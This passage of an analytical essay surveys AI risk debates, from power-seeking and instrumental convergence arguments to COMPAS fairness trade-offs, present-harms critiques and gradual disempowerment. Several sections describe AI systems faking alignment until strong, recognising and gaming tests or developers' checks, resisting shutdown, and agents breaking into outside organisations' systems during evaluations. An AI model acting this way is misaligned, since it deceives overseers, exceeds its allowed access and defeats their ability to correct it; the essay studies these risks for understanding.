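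Mistakes could also do far more harm. Carlsmith thinks an engineered virus is a better comparison than a plane crash, because a crash doesn't make the next one harder to prevent, while a virus becomes harder to contain each day it spreads. MIRI concludes that developers will have to solve many problems on "the first critical try", since tests in a harmless setting can't show what a system would do with a real chance of taking over.

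Carlsmith is less certain than MIRI that experience would come too late. He expects weaker systems to fail first, and those failures to provoke recalls, laws and perhaps international bans. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and nuclear accidents helped turn some countries away from nuclear power. He gives his fifth premise a 40% probability, which leaves a 60% chance that humanity avoids total disempowerment even after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. But he says these responses could fail if capabilities advance very quickly, or if badly aligned systems pretend to be well aligned until they are strong enough to stop.

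MIRI thinks people could draw the wrong lesson from early failures. The first systems to attempt deception will be bad at it, and some observers will conclude that AI deception is nothing to worry about. The more specific disagreement, then, is about whether people will have enough failures to learn from that are serious enough to get their attention but small enough to survive.

### Tests that a system can recognise

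Auditing a scoring algorithm works because it produces the same score for the same record, no matter who runs it. An agent that has a model of its overseers can respond differently when it thinks they are the ones testing it.

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that an agent would seize power if it could. Suppose also that such an agent would have a 1% chance of failing each test, independently of the others, while a safe one would always pass. If the agent passes 500 tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls below 0.1%, because a dangerous agent would have had less than a 1% chance of passing them all. But if a dangerous agent could recognise every test and always pass, the chance would stay at 10% however many tests it passed.

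So a perfectly fair scoring tool would be little evidence that people could control such an agent. It would show that its makers chose a sensible target, collected decent data and checked the results. AI developers need to do these things too, but a developer who did them all could still deploy an agent that only pretended to share their aims. On this view, the useful research is about understanding what goes on inside a system, limiting what it can do, and using more trustworthy systems to monitor it.

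Some people who worry about existential risk don't think the research divides so neatly. In the post *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make very cautious, inoffensive systems, and that people frustrated by them would turn against alignment itself. Stephen Casper agreed about the possible backlash, but disputed the general idea that existential safety work and near-term work do not overlap.

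### How strong a claim the argument needs

Thorstad thinks that defenders of the argument run together three claims about instrumental convergence:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

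Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he likes being paid. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to control the world, and most of the others have reasons besides expecting to fail. The argument for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Thorstad finds that the argument's defenders have given good reasons only for weaker claims.

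Some of them argue that misaligned systems would disempower people. Thorstad replies that a system which valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if systems care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everything. He thinks examples like the key collector don't show that systems would be this misaligned, because they involve very simple systems. Russell imagined a superintelligence that set out to cure cancer quickly by giving everyone tumours to experiment on. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, whether it would do this, and it refused for the right reasons.

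Other defenders rely on mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that keeping options open is better for most goals, in a precise sense of "most". In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room that offers a choice of two others. The three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, and the best outcome is in the room in four of them, so most rankings favour staying on.

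Thorstad points out that an agent might want to stay on for reasons other than disempowering people, such as saving whales. He also shows that the result is easy to change. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of ten connected states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it never returns. Ten of the twelve outcomes are now in Dreamland, so most rankings favour going there. If counting outcomes predicts what agents do, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If it doesn't, perhaps because any sensible agent would see little difference between ten ways of counting sheep, then it can't predict resistance to shutdown either.

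Thorstad's most damaging point is that training does not pick goals at random, so nobody can infer a trained system's goals just by counting the goals it could have had. Similarly, it is not a matter of luck that Thorstad would help an old lady across the road, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

The exchange with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence. It shows that the model could give the right answer, which MIRI never doubted. MIRI argues that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes, and Thorstad concedes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to admit it. Real incidents are better evidence here than interviews because they show what agents do when they can act.

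Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs. It concerns a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas his argument requires only that some of the systems people deploy seek power on a dangerous scale. Still, a defender has to give some reason to expect even a few such systems, and the theorems were meant to provide one.

### What a defender can still say

The best available reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and to similar criticism by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney imagines an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected value according to its own goals. To represent complete ignorance of those goals, he draws the agent's values at random, without favouring any outcome. He finds that power is useful for most goals, in several senses of "power".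 But he also proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every set of options an agent might face.

An invented example shows why. There are ten possible outcomes. A safe option lets the agent choose between two of them. A gamble gives it a 50% chance of choosing among all ten, and otherwise leaves it with one at random. A fussy agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Unless its favourite is one of the safe pair, the safe option is worth 0 and the gamble is worth

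0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

An easy-going agent values nine outcomes at 1 and only one at 0. The safe option is always worth 1 to it, and the gamble is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

Most fussy agents therefore take the gamble, while all the easy-going ones choose the safe option. Nobody can tell which option offers an agent more power, or which it will choose, without knowing what kind of goals it has.

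No agent of either kind can do better than a guaranteed choice among all ten outcomes. Tarsney similarly finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This supports the existential argument where it most needs support, because a superintelligence, unlike a modest AI assistant, might have such a chance.

The example doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because its agents care only about which outcome they end up with, not how they came to have the choice. An agent that wanted people to stay in control would count taking over as a loss. Carlsmith's 40% estimate concerns whether training can reliably produce such an agent, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether this will be hard.

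His fallback is more modest than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. If most possible goals favour seeking power, and developers can't easily check which goals a system has learned, they shouldn't be *extremely* confident before release that they have trained out the tendency to seek power. Being 95% sure, which is fine for a product the maker can recall, is not nearly enough for one it can't. This argument seems right and justifies caution, but it doesn't support a figure close to MIRI's 90%.

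Thorstad's critique doesn't support the one-problem view either. If he is right, advanced agents are less likely to seek dangerous amounts of power, and existential risk is smaller than Carlsmith thinks. But his reasons concern how capable systems learn values, so they don't apply to a loan-scoring algorithm, which has no values.

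## The view that present harms are the problem to work on

Some researchers think the question of what a superintelligent agent might want has had too much attention. They argue that AI is harming people now, and that it is usually possible to find out who is responsible.

The best-known statement of this view is a reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Three days later, the four replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands.

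People who hold this view tend to make three claims together, though each could be true without the others:

- AI already does real harm, and some groups bear much more of it than others.
- The cause lies in institutions and power, not in the goals of machines.
- Speculation about superintelligence serves the companies that build AI.

The harms that DAIR lists fall on people with little say over the technology, including immigrants at automated borders, gig workers, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, became known for showing that face-detection software could not find her face until she put on a white mask. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about existential risk, she said the "x-risk" that concerned her was being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She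 mentioned autonomous weapons, and people whom AI kills slowly by denying them health care, housing or economic opportunity.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how people discuss them. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that once people treat superintelligence as inevitable, they stop asking what kinds of AI society wants and ask only how to align the kind they expect.

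Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers make a milder version of the argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could in principle cause human extinction, but they think it very unlikely and want governments to tackle surveillance, manipulation, lost jobs and biased systems first. They don't share the suspicion about motives, since they believe that most people who raise the alarm are sincere.

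### Two ways to check a risk score

The best-known example of an unfair algorithm is COMPAS, an American score that predicts whether a defendant will be re-arrested. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters tested the score in Broward County, Florida, where officials used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who had been arrested for a new crime within two years.

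COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted anything from 5 up as "higher risk", which gave these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not re-arrested, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not re-arrested, scored higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Re-arrested, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Re-arrested, scored higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who were not re-arrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher risk. Among those who were re-arrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. So COMPAS tended to err against Black defendants and in favour of White ones.

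The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), denied that this was bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* defends what it calls predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk score should be right equally often for both groups. COMPAS does fairly well by that standard. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were re-arrested. A judge could therefore read the score in roughly the same way whatever the defendant's race.

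Both sides had their sums right. ProPublica began with what defendants went on to do and looked back at their scores, whereas Northpointe began with the scores and looked at what happened next. (There was a mistake in the data, but it doesn't settle the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had raised the overall re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, while barely changing the error rates on which ProPublica relied.)

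### Why the two standards conflict

It would be natural to ask for a score that passes both tests. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is generally impossible when one group is re-arrested more often than the other. The argument needs four quantities, each of them measured within one group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who are re-arrested.
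- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are re-arrested.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not re-arrested whom the score flagged anyway.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of re-arrested people whom the score failed to flag.

Take a group of *N* people. The score correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly, because that is what the positive predictive value means. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged. There are *N* × (1 − *p*) people who are not re-arrested, and dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

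FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, everything on the right is equal except the first term, so their false positive rates must differ. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People re-arrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
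| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People not re-arrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

An innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged, although nobody has treated the groups differently or made a mistake in the code.

Equalising the false positive rates means giving up something else. If PPV stays at 0.6 in both groups, the score can reach a 20% false positive rate in the first group only by missing 70% of the people who are re-arrested, instead of 30%. Chouldechova estimated that doing this with the real COMPAS data would also miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were re-arrested. Alternatively, both groups could have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%. But a flag would then mean a 78% chance of re-arrest in the first group and a 60% chance in the second.

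The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the score predicts perfectly. Chouldechova also found that letting PPV differ by even a small amount allows many more combinations of error rates. But someone still has to decide how much of one kind of fairness to trade for another.

This is a problem for the view that bad outcomes come from a badly specified objective, though a better objective might well help here. COMPAS predicts re-arrest, whereas courts care about re-offending, and the police never solve most property crime. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, some of the gap between the base rates (51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants in ProPublica's data) reflects policing rather than crime, and predicting re-offending would shrink it. But even if the designers could measure re-offending exactly, they would still have to choose how to share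 out the errors, as long as any gap remained and the predictions were imperfect. A better-specified objective would not remove that choice, because people disagree about how to make it.

### Justice and control

COMPAS is still under human control, and Broward County could raise the threshold or stop using the score tomorrow. The dispute is about who should go to jail because of other people's mistakes, and who gets to decide.

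The answer depends a lot on what officials do with the score. Suppose a judge holds everyone with a higher-risk score for 30 days longer than everyone else. Among the defendants who were never re-arrested, Black defendants would spend an average of

30 × (0.449 − 0.235) ≈ 6.4

more days in jail than White ones. Now suppose the county used the same scores to offer job training or drug treatment. A false positive would mean that someone got help they didn't strictly need, and White defendants who were later re-arrested would have the better complaint, because the score would have passed over 48% of them. Chouldechova notes that federal courts have a score intended for roughly this purpose. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

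Defendants also had little chance to challenge their scores. ProPublica reported that Northpointe did not disclose the calculation, so neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing the disparity. It was hard to establish even how many of the 137 answers in the COMPAS questionnaire the score used. Some researchers later described it as using all of them, but Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* replied that most play no part in the prediction.

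None of this shows that judges would do better alone. Chouldechova cites a large literature finding that statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals, and she does not want courts to abandon them. The justice argument allows courts to keep using the score, provided the people being scored can see how it works and have some say in what it is for.

### Blaming the builders or the machine

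COMPAS fits the claim that the cause lies in institutions. Officials bought the score and decided how to use it, and the company kept the calculation secret. The hospital score in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues can also be read this way. A defender of the one-problem view points to the choice of cost as the target, while a critic of institutions would ask why health care spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Changing the target would not fix that gap in spending.

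DAIR also insists on this because talking about AI systems as if they had minds can make the companies that built them look like bystanders. In its reply, DAIR says that accountability belongs with the builders, not with "the artifacts".

This is right about responsibility, but who is responsible is a separate question from how the harm comes about. Carlsmith could agree that a company that released a power-seeking agent was entirely at fault. He would still want to know why the agent sought power, because a careful, well-regulated company might have the same problem.

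*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers the related argument that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, malice or believing the hype. On this view, people can reduce the danger by dealing with those failings and don't need to study superintelligence. But almost any accident involves a human failing if you trace it back far enough. If careless delegation to an AI counts, so does everything else, and the argument is no use for deciding what to fix. The attempt to call every harm a "wrong objective" had the same weakness. Finding out which failings matter most might also require research on very capable systems.

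Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve people because AI depends on them for electricity, chips and data centres, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, from mining to chip-making, and that would take a long time to build. Governments would also have to give it autonomous weapons before it could kill people on a large scale. People would notice the danger at each of these steps and could stop.

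Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would be much use once a superintelligence existed. By definition it would be better than people at persuasion and planning, so it might obtain money and help without anyone deciding to hand over control. They take the earlier checkpoints more seriously, and point out that a pause in training is one of them.

That also weakens AlgorithmWatch's complaint about destiny. Loi and colleagues can fairly make it against executives who announce that they know how to build human-level AI, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did in 2025. The complaint doesn't fit MIRI, which wants a halt, or Carlsmith, who only gave odds, because neither treats the outcome as settled.

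### Whose interests the warnings serve

The crudest version of the suspicion about companies is that executives invented the danger of extinction to make their products sound powerful. A subtler version is that the warnings serve companies' interests whether or not anyone intends them to.

Loi and colleagues argue that existential risk costs a company nothing in the near term. In their view, profits are safe if AI stays controllable, and if it doesn't, nobody will be around to care about profits. Meanwhile, the company can fund safety research and look responsible without paying for the harms it causes now. They add that money from people worried about extinction has bought political access. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, ran a fellowship that placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's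 work on AI policy. The pause letter also had ties to the AI industry. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had co-founded OpenAI.

Swoboda and colleagues think the evidence that the warnings are a corporate strategy is thin. Industries with a dangerous product, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played the danger down. Former OpenAI staff complained to the US securities regulator in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks, which is an odd thing to do if talk of risk is good for business. A company that frightens politicians is also likely to get more regulation. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so he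 isn't a disinterested party either.)

The claim that attention to existential risk costs companies nothing is doubtful once that attention leads to a bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it might burden the state's AI companies, but he signed several bills about present harms such as deepfakes.

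Arguments from motive can also be made against both sides, and they have no bearing on whether a capable agent would resist being switched off. A vice president at Google co-wrote the Noema essay, and Google might well prefer that nobody made extinction a global priority. That doesn't make the essay wrong, any more than Musk's money makes the pause letter wrong.

Motives do matter in deciding who should write the rules. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) backed the DAIR reply and asked for government regulation instead of more self-regulation by the industry. This recommendation doesn't depend on the warnings being insincere. Anyone who believes them has, if anything, a stronger reason not to leave the rules to companies that are racing each other. Whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms is a separate question, which requires evidence about attention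 rather than motives.

### Systems that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many deployed AI systems don't work. Debates about AI ethics tend to overlook this, because they assume that a system does its job and then ask whether it does it fairly. Some systems are built for an impossible task, such as telling from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal. Others have engineering faults, fail in conditions that their makers didn't test, or never had the abilities that the seller advertised. Such systems can harm people without being biased or having any goal, and the harm may come with no benefit. Raji and colleagues suggest treating them as defective products under consumer protection and product liability law.

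COMPAS has some use, but its accuracy deserves scrutiny. One test of a risk score is how often it ranks a pair of defendants correctly. Guessing would be right half the time. ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk categories were right 63.6% of the time, and Northpointe's own study found 68%. The company described 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. Predictions of violent re-offending came true in only 20% of cases. These figures raise the question of whether a court should detain anyone on the basis of such a score, which comes before the choice between two kinds of fairness.

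Some people also use the functionality argument to answer existential worries, reasoning that those who can't build a decent risk score are unlikely to build a superintelligence. This doesn't follow, because predicting a stranger's next two years from a questionnaire may be impossible, however clever the software. AI systems can be very good at writing code even if they are bad at that kind of prediction.

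### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on *Against Predictive Optimization*, have made the most developed case that AI will leave society time to adjust. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change the world at the speed of other important technologies. They do not mean that it is trivial, and they stress in a later guide to the essay that its effects may be neither mundane nor predictable.

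Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from adoption. They argue that most benefits and harms come with adoption, which is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Adoption should be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals and regulators want evidence before they trust a new system. That gives existing institutions time to adapt. So Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient through better security, monitoring and audits, instead of relying on perfectly aligned models.

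By 2026 AI agents had become far more capable. METR, which tests them, estimated that the best could complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, succeeding about half the time. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

The functionality argument still holds for scoring systems, because better coding agents don't make re-arrest any easier to predict. It is out of date as a general description of AI, since an agent that can break into a company does work. However, the safeguards around that agent evidently failed, which is the kind of fault Raji and colleagues tell people to look for.

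Slow adoption may still describe the wider economy well, but it offered no protection here. The agents did their damage while their developers were testing them, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to trust them. The break-ins are also a problem for the checkpoint argument of Richards and colleagues, in which people choose what access to give a machine. Nobody had chosen to give these agents access to outside companies. On the other hand, people did find out, and the companies investigated, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect institutions to do. The incidents show that agents can exceed their limits, but not that agents seek lasting power or that people would fail to stop a more serious attempt.

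The break-ins support DAIR's demand for accountability more than its claim that machine goals are a distraction. OpenAI and Anthropic built the agents and ran the tests, so they are accountable for them. To prevent more, they also need to know why the agents broke in.

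## The view that present harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

People who put present harms first and people who worry about power-seeking agents tend to agree that they are talking about different risks. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk, told CNN that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not think were "existentially serious".

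The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, rejects this separation. She accepts that a biased score and human extinction are different harms, but argues that harms of the first kind can help cause the second. Disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs could each damage society a little, until it can't survive a shock it would once have recovered from.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

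Most writing about existential risk is about a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on the subject, defines a catastrophe as one decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe is more like climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a serious problem.

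She explains the process with ideas from systems analysis. A disturbance starts, perhaps with a trading error or a bug in one AI model. Systems that depend on the one that failed pass the error on, and some make it worse by treating bad output as good data. Feedback loops can also amplify harm on a larger scale, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. As the damage builds up, society gets worse at correcting itself. Past some threshold, a small disturbance can transform the whole system, much as a glass under growing pressure suddenly shatters.

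An invented example shows how slow damage can make a survivable shock fatal. Let *D* be the damage a society is carrying, on a scale where it can no longer repair anything at 100. Each year it suffers *a* points of new damage and repairs a share of the old, and that share shrinks as *D* grows:

yearly change in *D* = *a* − (0.5 − 0.005*D*) × *D*

If *a* is 8, *D* settles at 20, where repairs also come to 8 points a year. A 30-point shock raises *D* to 50, but it then falls back to 20. Only a shock that pushes *D* past 80 leads to collapse, because from there the society suffers more damage each year than it repairs. If AI raises the new damage to 12 points a year, *D* settles at 40, so life is worse but stable. The tipping point also drops to 60, so the same 30-point shock now takes *D* to 70 and the society never recovers. If the new damage exceeds 12.5 points a year, the society collapses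 without any shock.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this view with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, people can't tell whether a message really comes from someone they know, and democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. After years of fake news, people don't trust one another enough to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

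Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't put a probability on it. It also relies on harms much bigger than an unfair score, including AI-designed pathogens and networks of hijacked devices that can attack a national grid. She cites the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues as an example of a social risk, but discrimination plays only a small part in her scenario, and she says not all social risks have existential implications. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think the hospital score made no difference to humanity's survival.

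### Raising the odds of other catastrophes

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim. They borrow Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without itself being one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not destroy humanity but could push countries to build and use weapons that would.

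Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think existing AI may be a risk factor because it changes who has power over whom. Governments that fear losing an AI race may neglect safety, invest in autonomous weapons and cooperate less on other dangers. Technology companies have become hard for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before they reached an agreement. Surveillance systems also give governments more power over their citizens.

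This account doesn't need AI to cause a collapse, because a nuclear war or a pandemic would do that. The difficulty is in saying how much AI adds. Suppose it raised the chance of a great-power war this century from 10% to 12%, and one such war in 50 led to permanent collapse. The extra existential risk would be

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 1 in 2,500. That would be enough to matter, but both inputs are invented and nobody has good figures for either. AI might also reduce some of these risks, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that they are not trying to work out the net effect.

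### A society steered by what it can measure

Kasirzadeh's disruptions come from many directions and coincide partly by bad luck. Paul Christiano's post *What failure looks like* (2019) suggests a reason they might all push the same way. Trial and error can teach a campaigner how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can easily measure that. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching measurable goals but helps less with others, so reducing reported crime gets easier much faster than preventing crime.

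At first, people will notice when a proxy goes wrong and fix it. For example, when the police stop recording complaints, a reformer will change the target. But as the economy and the law become too complicated for people to follow, they will need machines to design the fixes too, and those machines will also have measurable targets. Eventually, companies will profit mainly by manipulating customers, and police forces will make people feel safe by hiding their failures.

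Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. He calls this going out "with a whimper".

The second part of the post describes a more sudden ending. Training may produce systems that seek influence, and these will behave well as long as that is the best way to gain influence. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them might stop cooperating at once, and people might be unable to recover. Christiano sees no clear distinction between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that was never pursuing the proxy. A slow decline could therefore end in the kind of takeover that Carlsmith and MIRI fear.

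### Ngo's objection and Christiano's reply

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the first part of this story described a separate danger. He argued that if AI systems suppress human objections as part of a deliberate plan, they are misaligned agents of the familiar kind. If they are narrow tools, they may do some harm, but he found it hard to see why they would threaten humanity's long-term future. His example of such a tool was Facebook's news feed, which he thought pushed people towards political polarisation without being an agent.

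Christiano replied that the systems in both parts of his story understand the world in detail, and that he hadn't meant narrow tools. He didn't think the news feed meaningfully steered the future, any more than a toaster steers the world towards toast. If it caused polarisation, that was a side effect, and a better news feed would not be better at polarising people. He said that if "agent" covers everything that does steer the future, then he was talking about agents, and he agreed that systems that don't were not a concern.

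That reply limits what the post can show about present harms. A benefit score or a hospital algorithm is much more like the toaster. Such tools might still matter as risk factors, or by getting institutions used to managing by numbers, but Christiano's argument doesn't show that they are early versions of what he fears.

Ngo also pointed out that powerful tools should help people shape the future, and that someone a few centuries ago could have given the same warning about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano agreed that people might benefit enormously, but he replied that an engine is equally useful for almost any long-term goal, whereas automated reasoning may be much more useful for goals that are easy to train. Human thinking has been almost the only thing steering the future, and he expects its influence to shrink relative to that of automated reasoning.

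Ngo and Christiano came closest to a testable disagreement when they discussed whether a system would learn to game its developers' checks. Developers train a system on feedback that is quick and easy to collect, but they can use slower checks that take more resources to decide whether to keep using it. Ngo thought that a system trained only on the quick feedback would have no reason to game the slower checks. Christiano expected developers to keep adjusting their systems until they passed those checks too. A system could then learn to impress people who review it after a year without doing anything they would approve of after a hundred years. By the end of the exchange, Ngo was more sympathetic to the argument, but they still disagreed about which goals a system would learn from its training.

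### Institutions that stop needing people

Kasirzadeh and Christiano say little about why institutions serve people as well as they do now. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it is largely because institutions need people. People influence governments and companies deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also have influence without trying, because companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers who will follow orders. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour are about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%.

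Governments that live on oil revenue don't need much tax from their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make every large institution less dependent on people in a similar way. Competition would push companies to replace workers. Governments would come to rely on taxing AI profits, and their automated police and armies wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

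One institution can't easily make up for another. If people lost their wages, the state could pay them an income, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of this process as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It recommends focusing on how AI enters the economy and on meeting people's needs, because no single system causes the problem.

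Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably and even get richer while losing their say over the direction of the economy, culture and government. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each one did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems, which is most of what Russell and MIRI want, would not be enough. Some readers have objected that institutions were never very well aligned, and that the last step, in which AI systems run everything and ignore what people want, is an ordinary alignment failure. The objection has some force, because if the AI systems in charge really cared about people, they could presumably give them back some control.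 But a system that faithfully serves a company or a ministry has no instruction to do so.

### One chain, link by link

Suppose a woman loses her job and meets an automated system at each stage of looking for another. The table below builds a chain from her case to a catastrophe, to show how much of it has been observed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, an October 2026 position paper by Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and Huan Liu, collects the studies that provide much of the evidence on social media and chatbots.

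| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The employment office gives her less help because of her score | Partly observed | Allhutter and colleagues documented the design of Austria's system, not its effect on careers |
| Employers' software keeps rejecting her for similar reasons | Conjecture | Li and colleagues suggest that relying on similar recommendations may reinforce a bias across many decisions |
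| Her news feed rewards her anger | Partly observed | Users whose outrage won approval expressed more outrage later, which doesn't prove that they felt angrier |
| A chatbot keeps agreeing with her, and she finds other people less satisfying to talk to | Early evidence | A three-week study of flattering chatbots found effects of this kind |
| Millions of people like her stop trusting institutions, which get worse at correcting their mistakes | Conjecture | None for the whole link |
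| A shock arrives and governments can't respond | Conjecture | COVID-19 showed how quickly a shock can spread, but AI did not cause the weaknesses it exposed |
| Civilisation never recovers | Conjecture | No precedent |

Most of the evidence is for the links near the top of the chain. If each of the four conjectural links had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 6% of the time, and the other three links would also have to hold. But this is only one of many chains, and a society could follow several at once.

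Even the links with some evidence are less certain than they look. Li and colleagues also describe a four-week experiment that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found no significant effect on the outcomes it measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely. Social media use is associated with feeling better in some teenagers and feeling worse in others, and has little connection to how the rest feel.

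Li and colleagues think safety testers check each answer a system gives but miss what happens to a person over hundreds of answers, a mistake they call "trajectory neglect." They are right that gradual harm is harder to detect and that this doesn't make it less serious. But their "accumulative risk" means harm of any size that builds up with use, and they don't argue that it will reach an existential threshold. They mainly propose longer studies of people and institutions, which could test the upper half of the table but can't test the last row.

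### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing only the feedback that makes things worse. In their stories, he says, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people notice what is happening to them, disagree about what it means and organise.

The invented society above had a tipping point only because its ability to repair damage fell as the damage grew. If it kept repairing half of its damage every year, 12 points of new damage a year would leave the total at 24, and the society would recover from any shock. It would do better still if growing damage made people try harder to repair it.

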